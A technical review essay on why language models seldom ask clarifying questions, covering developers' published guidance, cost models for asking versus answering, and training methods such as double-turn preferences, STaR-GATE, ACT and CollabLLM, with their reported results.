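Prompting is the usual evidence that models are able to ask, but it may only make them more willing. When Zhang and colleagues encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions, it did so for well over a third of vague queries. It asked about complete queries just as readily, so there was no sign that it could tell when to ask. They conclude that the ability "resides in the pretrained weights" and that something suppresses it, but they didn't run the pretrained version, so the result can't show that the ability existed before post-training.

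Nguyen-Hien and colleagues offer better evidence that models can find an ambiguity when something makes them look for it. Their method, REVOIR, uses an ordinary language model without further training and takes it through a fixed procedure:

1. The model lists several things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible questions and simulates the user's answer under each interpretation.
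3. It estimates how much better its reply would be with that answer.
4. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the cost of the question.

They tested this on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about ingredients. With REVOIR, Llama 3.1 70B satisfied about half of each user's preferences, almost the same as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. On ambiguous factual questions, models using REVOIR also gave more correct answers than the same models reasoning freely, because they rarely asked when they reasoned freely.

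The models could therefore list the possible interpretations but didn't normally do so. This counts against a simple lack of ability as the explanation and fits the view that training taught them a habit of answering. But every task in both tests had hidden information, so neither test shows how often REVOIR would ask about a clear request. The users were also language models.

### What developers tell their models

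Models may ask few questions partly by design. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, called for clarifying questions "when necessary", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", the blogger thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

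OpenAI (2025) also discusses clarifying questions in the October 2025 version, in its treatment of the risk of pursuing the wrong objective. Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to this guidance.

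This guidance leaves a good deal of room for asking, more than GPT-5.4 used on VagueBench. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they already do. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and write that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to bring them closer to it.

Anthropic is more explicit in favour of answering. Its *System Prompts* contains the instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in the company's apps. According to the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, people who leave minor details out of a request typically want Claude "to make a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer otherwise, as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a search or a look at the user's calendar could supply the missing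 information, Claude should try that before asking. A 2025 prompt already instructed Claude to address even an ambiguous query before requesting clarification.

These instructions can't explain the results on VagueBench. They don't apply to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, and Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same one-line prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still asked about fewer than 9% of vague queries. Anthropic may, however, train Claude towards the behaviour it requests in its prompts. If a developer tells raters to prefer a reasonable attempt to a clarifying question, preference training puts that decision into effect, and the model would ask less even if raters could see the next turn.

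The published guidance is also incomplete. Anthropic has since written prompts for newer models, such as Claude Opus 5. Simon Willison, a software blogger, notes that important parts of the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 remain unpublished. Readers could learn more about what developers reward from the instructions given to raters, but neither the Model Spec nor the system prompts include them.

### A draft that the user can correct

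Users may prefer a quick draft because correcting it can take less effort than answering a question first. Let $p$ be the probability that the model guesses the right interpretation. Let $c_q$ be the cost to the user of reading and answering a question, and $c_r$ the cost of correcting a wrong draft, both measured against a correct answer worth 1. If the user corrects every wrong draft, the two approaches are worth

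$$\text{answer first: } 1 - (1-p)\,c_r \qquad\qquad \text{ask first: } 1 - c_q$$

Asking first is better only if $c_q$ is smaller than $(1-p)\,c_r$. In the football example $p$ is 0.6, so a question would have to burden the user less than 40% as much as a correction. If $c_q$ and $c_r$ are both 0.1, answering first is worth 0.96 and asking first 0.90.

This changes when users miss some of the mistakes. If they notice only a share $d$ of the wrong drafts, and an unnoticed mistake makes the answer worthless, answering first is worth

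$$1 - (1-p)\,\big[\,d\,c_r + (1-d)\,\big]$$

With the same costs and $d = 0.5$, this comes to 0.78, below the 0.90 for asking. Asking becomes better once users fail to notice more than one in six wrong drafts. Anyone who meant soccer would notice that the answer names an American football team, but a user who receives a long report on a slightly different question may not notice the difference. Wen and colleagues found that research agents often produce such reports.

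Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated both situations. When the user could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, whereas that total rose with the other methods. REVOIR often calculated that asking first added nothing. This is partly a result of the setup. The simulated user corrected any answer that missed their intent, so $d$ was close to 1 in the notation above, and messages below a word limit carried no penalty, which left little reason to ask.

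Evidence about real users is thin. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". That preference is about waiting, and a clarifying question is quick to produce, although it delays the result. Two months later OpenAI let GPT-5.4 Thinking show a plan at the start, so that users can redirect it while it works. This checks the model's understanding without needing a reply from users who are happy with the plan. OpenAI gives no figures on how often people correct these plans.

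If users do prefer drafts, then raters who choose direct answers are expressing a real preference. Preference training would still cause models to ask less, but for many requests that would be what users want.

### Offers at the end of a reply

Assistants that rarely ask what a user meant may still end a reply with "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" This looks like a follow-up question and will be included in any count of question marks. It resembles Benotti and Blackburn's example of an assistant that has booked a table and asks whether the user needs a taxi.

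Closing offers do little grounding because the model has already chosen an interpretation and acted on it. A user who replies "yes, please" gives some evidence of accepting the answer, but so does a user who ignores the offer and moves on to the next request. An offer can check understanding if it names another interpretation, as in "If you meant soccer, I can look that up instead."

*When to Ask, When to Answer* tested a system that mostly offered to add an item to the user's cart or to help with something else. Only a handful of its questions were about which object the user meant. It was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a system that never asked anything. Because questions carried a penalty, its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for the system that never asked.

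The origin of the habit is unclear. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…", but didn't explain why the model used it. Another update to the same model, less than two weeks earlier, had aimed to reduce "unnecessary dead ends". That update could have encouraged the phrasing, though "dead ends" may refer to refusals.

Preference training could have encouraged these closing offers even if it discouraged clarification questions. Unlike a clarification question, a closing offer comes with a full answer, and raters comparing two good answers might find the one with an offer more attentive. The UltraFeedback data don't support this guess, since the preferred replies contained fewer questions of every kind, including offers. Newer preference data could differ. Counting closing offers separately from other questions in preferred and rejected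 replies would show whether raters reward them.

Developers may also want conversations to continue, or to stop at the right time. Anthropic instructs Claude not to try to keep a user talking when they want to end the conversation. A training method that scores longer conversations more highly would instead encourage models to prolong them, probably with offers of further help much more often than with good clarification questions.

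### What would separate the causes

To separate these causes, researchers would have to change them one at a time in the same model. They could start from one open pretrained model and vary three things:

- **The example dialogues.** One version would stay as it is, and the other would include clarification questions where a request needs them.
- **The preference pairs.** One version would keep every pair, and the other would leave out those in which a clarification question lost to a direct answer.
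- **The rewards for checkable answers.** One version would give a question no credit, and the other would let the model receive a reply and continue the task.

Covering every combination requires eight models. Training each one three times, to see how much the results vary by chance, brings the total to 24. The researchers would test them without a system prompt to remove the influence of developers' written instructions.

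Each model would then receive the same requests in vague and complete versions, both with and without permission to ask. If a model recognizes vague requests but tends not to ask about them, permission should lead it to ask about those and not the complete ones. A model that can't tell them apart would ask about both equally often. Annotators should count clarifications, follow-ups and closing offers separately. Testing whether a question was worth asking would require some conversations with real users who can correct a wrong draft.

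The tests would also have to be much larger than the one Shaikh and colleagues ran on the emotional support conversations. If preference training cut the rate of clarification questions from 3% to 2% of messages, researchers would need about 3,800 messages from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the messages are independent. Shaikh and colleagues had at most 1,100. Researchers would need fewer if every request in the test required clarification, because the rates should be higher and a difference easier to detect.

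Until someone runs such an experiment, we can estimate how much of the shortfall preference training caused, even roughly, only for follow-up questions. Preference training accounts for 24% of Llama's shortfall from the human supporters' rate after DPO and 20% after PPO, and most of the rest was already there in the pretrained model. In Mistral the share is 34%, but without a figure for the pretrained model we can't tell how much of the rest was already there. So if the human supporters' rate is the right standard, preference training explains roughly a fifth to a third of the shortfall in follow-up questions in these small models from 2023.

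The share could be larger in commercial assistants. The gap in follow-ups between OpenAI's older version of GPT-3.5 and the ChatGPT version was over four times as large as the effect of preference training in Llama or Mistral, but the older version may also have gone through preference training. The counts of clarification questions before and after DPO are too small to support any estimate.

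## Can replies be judged by what happens next?

Raters can't see what a question leads to, but developers can continue the conversation before anyone judges the reply. They can do this without changing DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the labels on pairs of replies, STaR-GATE changes the examples that a model imitates, and a Google method called ACT changes which replies are compared with each other. In all three, language models simulate the users.

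### One more exchange before the verdict

Zhang, Knox and Choi call their labels double-turn preferences. In the version they describe for human raters, a rater shown a clarification question replies to it, sees the model's answer, and judges the question by that answer.

In their experiments, simulated users did the rating. The researchers started from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches for which up to five annotators had each picked out an answer from Wikipedia. If the annotators gave two different answers, the researchers created two simulated users, each wanting one of them. These users know what they meant, which people rating a stranger's message usually don't. For each search, the labelling works like this:

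1. One model writes six candidate clarification questions, and another writes a direct answer.
2. For each question, a user simulator writes each user's reply, based on the answer that user wants.
3. A third model answers the search again, with the question and the reply in view.
4. Each question scores the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users who wanted that answer.
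5. In each pair, the higher score wins. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

DPO then trains on the winners and losers in the usual way.

### Averages and votes

The rule for combining several users' results can decide which reply wins. In the football example, 60% of users mean American football and 40% mean soccer. If the direct answer satisfies everyone who meant American football, and the question leads to the right answer 90% of the time for either sport, the direct answer has an average accuracy of 0.6 and the question 0.9, so averaging favors the question.

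Now suppose that each user votes for the reply that got them the right answer, with ties going to the direct answer. Everyone who meant American football votes for the direct answer, because it was right and the question could at best tie with it. 90% of the soccer users vote for the question. The rest got a wrong answer either way, so their votes go to the direct answer. The question gets 0.4 × 0.9, or 36% of the votes, and the direct answer gets 64%. The conversations and their results haven't changed, but training on these votes now teaches the model to guess.

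Zhang, Knox and Choi's prose and one of their diagrams describe something like this vote, with the win going to the reply that most users prefer. But the formula they give for the labels is an average. How ties count also makes a large difference:

| Rule | Direct answer | Question | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | Question |
| Vote, ties go to the direct answer | 64% | 36% | Direct answer |
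| Vote, ties count half for each | 35% | 65% | Question |
| Vote, ties don't count | 14% | 86% | Question |

Ties matter because 58% of users do equally well with either reply, while 36% do better with the question and 6% do better with the direct answer. A tie should count a little against the question, since answering it took the user some effort, but a full vote is far too much. If each tie counts as a full vote for the direct answer, a question that works 90% of the time can win only if the most common reading covers less than 44% of users. Yet the question has higher average accuracy until that share reaches 90%. In the formula for the ideal model, with $\beta = 1$ and every vote kept as a separate comparison, a 10% asking rate falls to 5.9% when ties go to the direct answer and rises to 17% when they count half for each reply.

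Average accuracy has weaknesses too. The label records which reply won but not by how much, so a question that helps one user in a hundred gets the same label as one that helps thirty. Zhang, Knox and Choi also give every distinct answer equal weight, however many people would want it. If 95% of users meant American football, guessing would be right more often than asking. But with one simulated user for each sport, the guess scores only 0.5 and the question wins. Some distinct answers don't reflect different readings of the question. For a search about the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier, NQ-Open has one answer in kilograms and one in pounds.

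These problems affect a minority of the training data, because only about 10% of NQ-Open's training searches have more than one answer. The others have a single simulated user, so averaging and voting give the same label. The clarifying question is labeled as preferred if the direct answer was wrong and asking led to the right one. Most of the training therefore rewards asking when the model's guess would be wrong, whether or not the search was ambiguous.

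### More questions and better answers

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B this way. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned ones had already seen all of NQ-Open. They first fine-tuned the models on clarification questions written by GPT-4. The test used 1,960 searches from AmbigQA, in which annotators had marked ambiguous searches and supplied an answer for each reading. Of these, 788 had one answer and 1,172 had 3.7 on average. GPT-4 simulated the users in the test, so models couldn't benefit from quirks of the simulator used in training.

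The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the whole test, then for unambiguous searches, then for ambiguous ones. An answer given after a clarifying question counts only if it goes to the user who wanted that answer.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 / 25.4 / 16.8 | 24.8 / 31.2 / 19.2 | 21.1 / 26.1 / 16.8 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 / 31.0 / 21.6 | 31.5 / 37.6 / 26.5 | 28.8 / 35.7 / 23.6 |
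| Always asks, DPO on single-turn labels | 28.3 / 31.0 / 25.7 | 30.9 / 36.2 / 26.7 | 29.5 / 33.9 / 25.7 |
| Always asks, DPO on double-turn labels | 32.8 / 38.3 / 28.2 | 36.5 / 42.9 / 31.7 | 33.9 / 40.7 / 28.6 |
| Chooses, fine-tuning only | 21.3 / 25.6 / 18.4 | 28.2 / 35.3 / 23.5 | 20.3 / 22.3 / 19.0 |
| Chooses, DPO on double-turn labels | 24.3 / 28.9 / 21.1 | 29.1 / 35.2 / 25.1 | 24.6 / 28.2 / 22.2 |

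Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels from an existing reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. This is the paper's main result, but it compares systems that always ask, so it doesn't show that the model learned to ask when it would otherwise have answered.

The last two rows show how often the models asked when they had the choice. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 asked on about 12% of searches, Llama 3 on 40% and Gemma on 43%. After DPO on double-turn labels, they asked on about 56%, 57% and 61%. DPO made Mistral ask fewer follow-up questions in Shaikh and colleagues' experiment, whereas here it made all three models ask more. The models and tasks also differed, but this again suggests that the comparisons used in training matter more than the algorithm.

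Oddly, double-turn labels helped more on unambiguous searches. They beat single-turn labels by about 7 points there for every model, and by 2.5 to 5.0 points on ambiguous searches. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarification questions can also help a model find the right answer to a clear search. The simulated user may be partly responsible, because it bases its replies on the answer it wants. If the model asks whether the person is a man or a woman, this user can answer, while a real user who searched for the name may not know. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can give a useful hint without containing it.

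A stricter simulator would reduce this problem. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o plays a user who gives the clarification only if the model's question matches a reference question in meaning, and otherwise says that the question is irrelevant. The paper argues in its subtitle that "post-clarification answering remains the bottleneck", and the scores above are consistent with this. Even with double-turn labels, F1 on ambiguous searches was only about 30, so the 90% success rate in the football example is generous for small models. If the question in that example led to the right answer only 60% of the time, asking it would be no better than guessing.

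### Did the models ask about the right searches?

In their abstract, Zhang, Knox and Choi report a 3% improvement in deciding when to ask. They count a direct answer as the right decision if the search was unambiguous and the model's answer was correct. By this measure, the Llama 2 system was right 61.9% of the time. Directly answering the same share of searches, chosen at random, scored 55.4%. A separate model trained to decide when to ask scored 57.7%, and prompting a model to consider first whether the search was ambiguous scored 60.1%. With Llama 3 and Gemma, the system beat random choice by about 4 points.

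The systems did little better than chance at identifying which searches people had judged ambiguous. They matched the human labels 53.7% to 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% to 52.1% for random choice. A system that asked about every search would have matched them 60% of the time, because 60% of the test searches are ambiguous. The separate model trained to decide when to ask matched them 59.0% of the time with Llama 2.

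Zhang, Knox and Choi argue that their system asks when a question would help this particular model and not when the model couldn't use the reply. Its F1 was 0.4 points higher than the separate model's with Llama 2 and 2.9 points higher with Gemma. But if a model asks when it doesn't know the answer, some of its questions will be about things the user stated clearly. Systems that could choose whether to ask scored 7 to 9 points lower than those that always asked, though they asked about only roughly 60% of the searches.

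### Practising on invented people

Most requests don't have a short answer that a program can check. A good reply to someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview, for example, may depend on who they are. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues developed STaR-GATE for requests of this kind. The model generates conversations, keeps the most useful ones and learns to imitate them, rather than training on preference pairs.

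The Questioner, Mistral 7B Instruct, is the model being trained. The Roleplayer, Mixtral 8x7B, plays a person from a written description that the Questioner can't see. The Oracle, GPT-4, sees the description and writes an ideal reply to the request without any conversation. One of the 110 invented people is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. When Zara asks about job interviews, the Oracle tells her to check her internet connection, since the interview will probably be online.

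For every pairing of a person with a request, the Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations, each with up to three questions. The method keeps the conversation $s$ with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

where $t$ is the request, $g$ is the Oracle's reply and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original Mistral model gives to that reply. If Zara has mentioned the Andes, advice about her internet connection becomes less surprising and the score goes up. A question therefore gets credit for revealing what a well-informed adviser would have used.

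The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the selected conversations and use the new version to produce conversations for a different set of people and requests. They repeat this for three rounds in all. Training covers only the Questioner's words, so the Questioner doesn't learn to imitate Zara.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final replies to the original model's in 72% of comparisons on new people and requests. With about 300 comparisons, the standard error is under 3 points. The win rate was lower with other Roleplayers, at 65% with Mistral 7B after two rounds and 62% with Gemma 7B after one. GPT-4 also wrote the Oracle's replies, and as judge it was prompted to pick the reply that better suited the user's background and preferences, so a reply that mentions a personal detail such as sailing has an advantage. With Llama 3 8B in all three roles, the trained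 model won 65% of comparisons after one round, almost the same as the 66% it won with GPT-4 as the Oracle, though GPT-4 was still the judge.

Besides the selected questions, the model trains on the final replies that its previous version wrote after those conversations, a safeguard the researchers call regularisation. Without these replies, the win rate fell from round to round because the model forgot how to answer. In one example, Zara explains her background and the model responds with more questions about how she plans to present it. Training on the Oracle's replies caused a different problem, because the model learned to mention details that nobody had told it. In one reply, it advised Zara, who has no python, to practise her answers with her pet python, Nimbus. The win rate for this version settled at 50%, no better than the original model.

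Another test suggests that better questions explain only a small part of the 72%, and that most of the improvement came from learning to use what the user had said. In this test, the original model wrote the final reply in the trained model's conversations. These replies beat those based on the original model's own conversations 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three.

The original model asked questions too, so the 72% also doesn't show whether asking is better than not asking. The Questioner's instructions required both models to reply with an open-ended question every time, under threat of a $2,000 charge for giving an answer instead. STaR-GATE therefore teaches a model what to ask and how to use the reply, but not whether to ask.

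Two later methods are closely related. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains on failed conversations as well as successful ones, making the successes more likely and the failures less likely, and it also trains the model to summarise what it has learned about the user. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes Gemma to build a profile of the user by asking a sequence of questions. Gemma's score on Rouge, which measures word overlap with reference texts, rose from 0.4 to 0.68, but this overlap doesn't guarantee that the questions would help anyone.

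### Making asking compete with answering

If a model samples two replies to the same message, both will often be answers, so comparing them doesn't teach it whether to ask. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), in which every comparison pairs a reply that asks a clarifying question with one that answers.

ACT starts from a small set of conversations in which the assistant sometimes asks clarifying questions. In one, a user with a table of a company's finances asks, "What is the recorded investment for Americas?" The table lists 3,419 for lease receivables and 6,726 for loan receivables, so the assistant asks which kind the user means. ACT treats the assistant's real reply as the preferred one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite. Here the rejected reply gives the answer $3,419, and when the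 real assistant answered, the rejected reply is a clarifying question.

During training, the model also writes its own reply to each conversation, and ACT updates the pair in one of two ways:

- If the model answers where the real assistant asked, or the reverse, its reply becomes the loser.
- If it chooses the same action as the real assistant, ACT checks the result. After a question, Gemini plays the user and the conversation continues until the model tries to answer. If the answer is good enough, the whole exchange becomes the winner, and otherwise it becomes the loser.

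DPO then updates the model on the new pair. The action taken in the original conversation is always treated as the right one, whatever the outcome. If the assistant in that conversation asked a pointless question, a model's immediate correct answer is still marked as the worse reply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the questions in the data are well timed, and that noisy data could teach a model to ask unnecessary ones.

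They tested ACT on questions about financial tables (PACIFIC), questions about a passage of text (Abg-CoQA) and requests for database queries (AmbigSQL). The base model was Zephyr, the chat model whose recipe Shaikh and colleagues followed in their checkpoint experiment. The table compares ACT with supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations. The decision score averages the F1 scores for asking and for answering. The result score measures the final answer by word and number overlap for tables, similarity of meaning for passages, and the share of queries that return the right data for databases.

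| Task | Conversations | Decision score, SFT / ACT | Result score, SFT / ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial tables | 50 | 69.0 / 82.2 | 61.3 / 61.9 |
| | 100 | 82.3 / 86.0 | 60.3 / 62.0 |
| | 250 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 63.3 / 65.7 |
| Text passages | 50 | 44.6 / 52.3 | 64.2 / 68.8 |
| | 100 | 52.6 / 51.1 | 69.4 / 71.4 |
| | 250 | 53.5 / 53.3 | 66.2 / 75.1 |
| Database queries | 50 | 77.4 / 80.7 | 21.9 / 43.6 |
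| | 100 | 97.2 / 99.3 | 43.3 / 48.0 |
| | 250 | 99.7 / 99.8 | 51.0 / 52.3 |

ACT's final answers were better in every row. On the financial tables with 50 conversations, though, it improved greatly at deciding when to ask, but its final answers improved by only 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues report a 35.7% gain on this task, but that is relative to a fine-tuned Gemini model that did badly. For text passages, ACT was no better than fine-tuning at deciding when to ask once it had 100 conversations. The labels in that dataset may be too unreliable to learn from, because the annotators often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous (their agreement score was 0.26, against 0.62 for the financial tables).

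ACT's advantage on database queries shrank quickly with more data. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 14,000 examples scored 63.1, well above ACT's score with 250 conversations, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.5 with ten example conversations in its prompt. Chen and colleagues designed ACT for cases where data are scarce and expect ordinary fine-tuning to catch up when there is more.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of ACT to measure how much simulating what happens next helps. On the financial tables with 50 conversations, a version without simulated continuations had a decision score of 81.4, almost the same as the full method's 82.2. But its answers after a clarification question scored 50.1, compared with 57.2 for the full method. The simulation therefore helped the model use the user's reply, while its ability to decide when to ask came almost entirely from the human conversations. When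 both actions in each pair were chosen at random, the decision score dropped to 63.2, below plain fine-tuning.

Zephyr had already been through the kind of training that made Mistral ask fewer follow-up questions, but fifty conversations were still enough to teach it to clarify on a narrow task. Chen and colleagues also applied ACT to the pretrained Mistral model, which ended with a lower decision score than Zephyr (75.7 against 82.2). At least in this case, Zephyr's earlier training did not make it harder to teach.

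### What each method takes for granted

| | Double-turn preferences | STaR-GATE | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Repeated fine-tuning | DPO |
| Data | About 64,600 searches | 25,000 pairings of a person with a request | 50 to 250 conversations |
| A good result is | The exact answer a user wanted | A reply close to one written with full knowledge of the user | A final answer close to the correct one |
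| What decides when to ask | The results, with ties going to the direct answer | Nothing, since the prompt demands a question | The human conversations |

ACT needs by far the least data, but it requires existing good conversations and a commercial model to classify replies and simulate the user throughout training. A model can also supply the labels. In the financial conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels for whether an assistant's turn was a question or an answer matched people's 98.5% of the time, and ACT worked nearly as well with them as with human labels. Using a model's labels saves annotation, but it doesn't check whether the questions were worth asking.

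Double-turn preferences need only questions that each have one or more known answers, but they take a lot of simulation. Six candidate questions for each search require nearly 390,000 simulated exchanges, and more where a search has several users. STaR-GATE needs no human labels, but each round takes 125,000 conversations, and the quality of the result depends on how closely the invented people resemble real ones. Its data includes no one who wants the same general advice on job interviews that anyone would get.

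Double-turn preferences are the only one of the three methods that uses results to determine whether the model should ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested them only on short factual answers that a program can compare exactly. To use the method for essays or travel plans, a developer would need another way to score the result, and the user's effort in answering would still count only to break ties.

The simulated users in all three methods also answer every question, and they usually have the information the model needs. A model trained on them therefore gets little experience of people who ignore the question, misread it or give up. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which reviews both double-turn preferences and ACT, still describes clarifying behaviour as scarce in practice.

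## What changes when the whole conversation is rewarded?

The benefit of some questions is spread over several exchanges. An assistant that asks about an article's tone in its first reply can use the answer in every paragraph it writes afterwards. Double-turn preferences credit a question only for its effect on one later reply, so other researchers have tried scoring the whole conversation. This is closer to what users care about, but it raises a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. If a conversation of ten exchanges ends well, the score doesn't show which of the ten replies helped, and training has to make some replies more probable than others.

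### Learning from finished conversations

When the best reply depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, a model rewarded only for its next message does best to guess. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) made this argument against ordinary RLHF in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* and tried an alternative. They had GPT-3.5 invent people with different backgrounds and tastes, then write both successful and failed conversations in which an agent teaches them a concept or recommends travel activities. GPT-3.5 also revised the conversations so that the people didn't reveal their preferences unprompted.

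The researchers then trained GPT-2, a far smaller model, with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of conversations. Each conversation is rewarded only at its end. The method estimates the value of each earlier point from the value of the point after it, so an early question can get credit for a good ending.

Twelve people talked to the small agent and to GPT-3.5, which was instructed to gather information. On a five-point scale for asking useful questions, the agent averaged 4.0 on both tasks, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.3 when teaching and 2.9 when recommending travel activities. GPT-3.5 tended to send long lists of questions. Hong and colleagues also staged conversations with confused or dissatisfied users. In the teaching task, raters gave the agent's questions 4.0, compared with 2.2 for a model trained only to imitate the successful conversations. In the travel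 task, the scores were closer, at 2.6 and 2.2.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, replaced success scores with preferences between two finished conversations. A seller's high opening price can look like a mistake until the sale closes, they point out, and a chatbot's question is just as hard to judge early. Their theory shows that the ideal model then has almost the same form as in ordinary RLHF:

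$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,Q(x,y)/\alpha}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$. $Q(x,y)$ replaces the reward $r(x,y)$. It is the average chance that a conversation continuing from reply $y$ will beat another conversation by the same model, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model along the way. A clarification question can therefore have a high $Q$ even if it looks like a poor reply on its own. Since nobody can observe $Q$ directly, Shani and colleagues train a second model to estimate it.

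They tested the method on simulated lessons. One small model played a teacher and another played a student, whose preferred way of learning the teacher didn't know. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference judgments. The best version beat RLHF trained on single-turn preferences in 95% of comparisons when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, and in 72% when it had 770 million.

Another of their baselines resembles double-turn preferences. They simulated the rest of the lesson after each of two candidate replies, compared the endings, and used the outcome to train a reward model for single replies. RLHF with this reward model did no better than RLHF on ordinary single-turn judgments, winning 48.5% of comparisons, and it lost to the whole-conversation method in 63%. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date because the model that produced the endings changes during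 training. If so, developers would have to keep simulating new endings throughout training. The results are all win rates, so they don't show how often the teachers asked questions.

### Scoring the futures of a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, assign credit more directly. They keep the conversation so far fixed, try different replies, and simulate what happens after each. They define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply as the expected score of the conversation that follows from it:

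$$\mathrm{MR}(x, y \mid g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid x, y)}\big[\,R(x, y, f \mid g)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $g$ is what the user wants, and $f$ is one possible continuation. $R$ scores the conversation as a whole, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that score over the continuations. The score is approximately

$$R \approx S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + I$$

- **Task result ($S$).** A program or a judge extracts the final document, code or answer from the conversation and compares it with a reference solution.
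- **Length ($N$).** This is the number of tokens the user has to read and write. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price per token, and the total deduction can't exceed 1.
- **Interactivity ($I$).** A language model rates from 0 to 1 how engaging the assistant is and how well it works out what the user needs.

Wu and colleagues estimate the expectation from samples because it can't be computed exactly. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the goal and told to start with vague requests, make little effort and occasionally make mistakes. For each candidate reply, the assistant and the simulated user continue the conversation three times, for up to two exchanges each. The reply's reward is the average score of the three resulting conversations.

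In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) using the programming library NLTK. Reply A supplies code at once, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Reply B asks which tokenizer to use and about other details. A judge that rates only the helpfulness of the reply prefers A, which looks more complete. Scoring by the task result alone gives both replies zero, since A's code is wrong and B has no code yet. Two exchanges later, the conversation that began with B has working code, and the multiturn-aware reward scores B well above A. Several researchers had suspected this fault in single-turn preferences, and the example shows it in one case.

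### Four ways to train on the reward

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B on these scores. For the SFT version, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation, and the highest-scoring one stayed in the conversation. Llama then learned to imitate the resulting conversations. The offline DPO version used the same conversations, but learned from pairs of replies to prefer the higher-scoring one.

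The other two versions, PPO and online DPO, run new simulations with the model as it changes, an approach that Shani and colleagues' result would support. PPO starts from the SFT version, and online DPO starts from the offline DPO version.

Each simulated user has one goal, so the replies are ranked separately for each user. DPO learns only from these rankings and ignores how far apart the scores are. In the football example, if only the next answer counted, DPO would favor the guess, as the vote between simulated users did. PPO uses the scores, so it would favor the question.

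The two-exchange window lets a soccer user correct the wrong answer and get the right one in the next exchange. The direct answer then scores nearly as well as the question for soccer users, and better for everyone else. This is reasonable for football scores, where a wrong guess does little harm, but it means looking further ahead doesn't always favor asking. In Wu and colleagues' own tasks, a first guess rarely matches what the user wants, so a question should score higher far more often.

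### Documents, code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested the models in simulated conversations on three tasks. In the document task, the user has one of 100 articles from the website Medium in mind, and the researchers measured the word overlap between the finished document and that article using a score called BLEU. They measured coding by the share of programs that passed their tests, and mathematics by the share of 200 hard problems that ended with a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged interactivity.

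One baseline was Llama 3.1 8B without further training. The other, called Proactive Base, was the same model with a long prompt that told it to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. Each cell gives the task result and then interactivity, both out of 100.

| Model | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 / 46.0 | 9.3 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 44.0 |
| Proactive Base | 35.0 / 62.0 | 11.0 / 33.7 | 12.5 / 46.0 |
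| CollabLLM, SFT | 35.2 / 68.0 | 11.7 / 42.0 | 13.5 / 58.0 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 / 78.0 | 14.0 / 40.7 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 36.4 / 82.0 | 12.3 / 46.7 | 15.5 / 50.0 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 / 92.0 | 13.0 / 52.0 | 16.5 / 60.0 |

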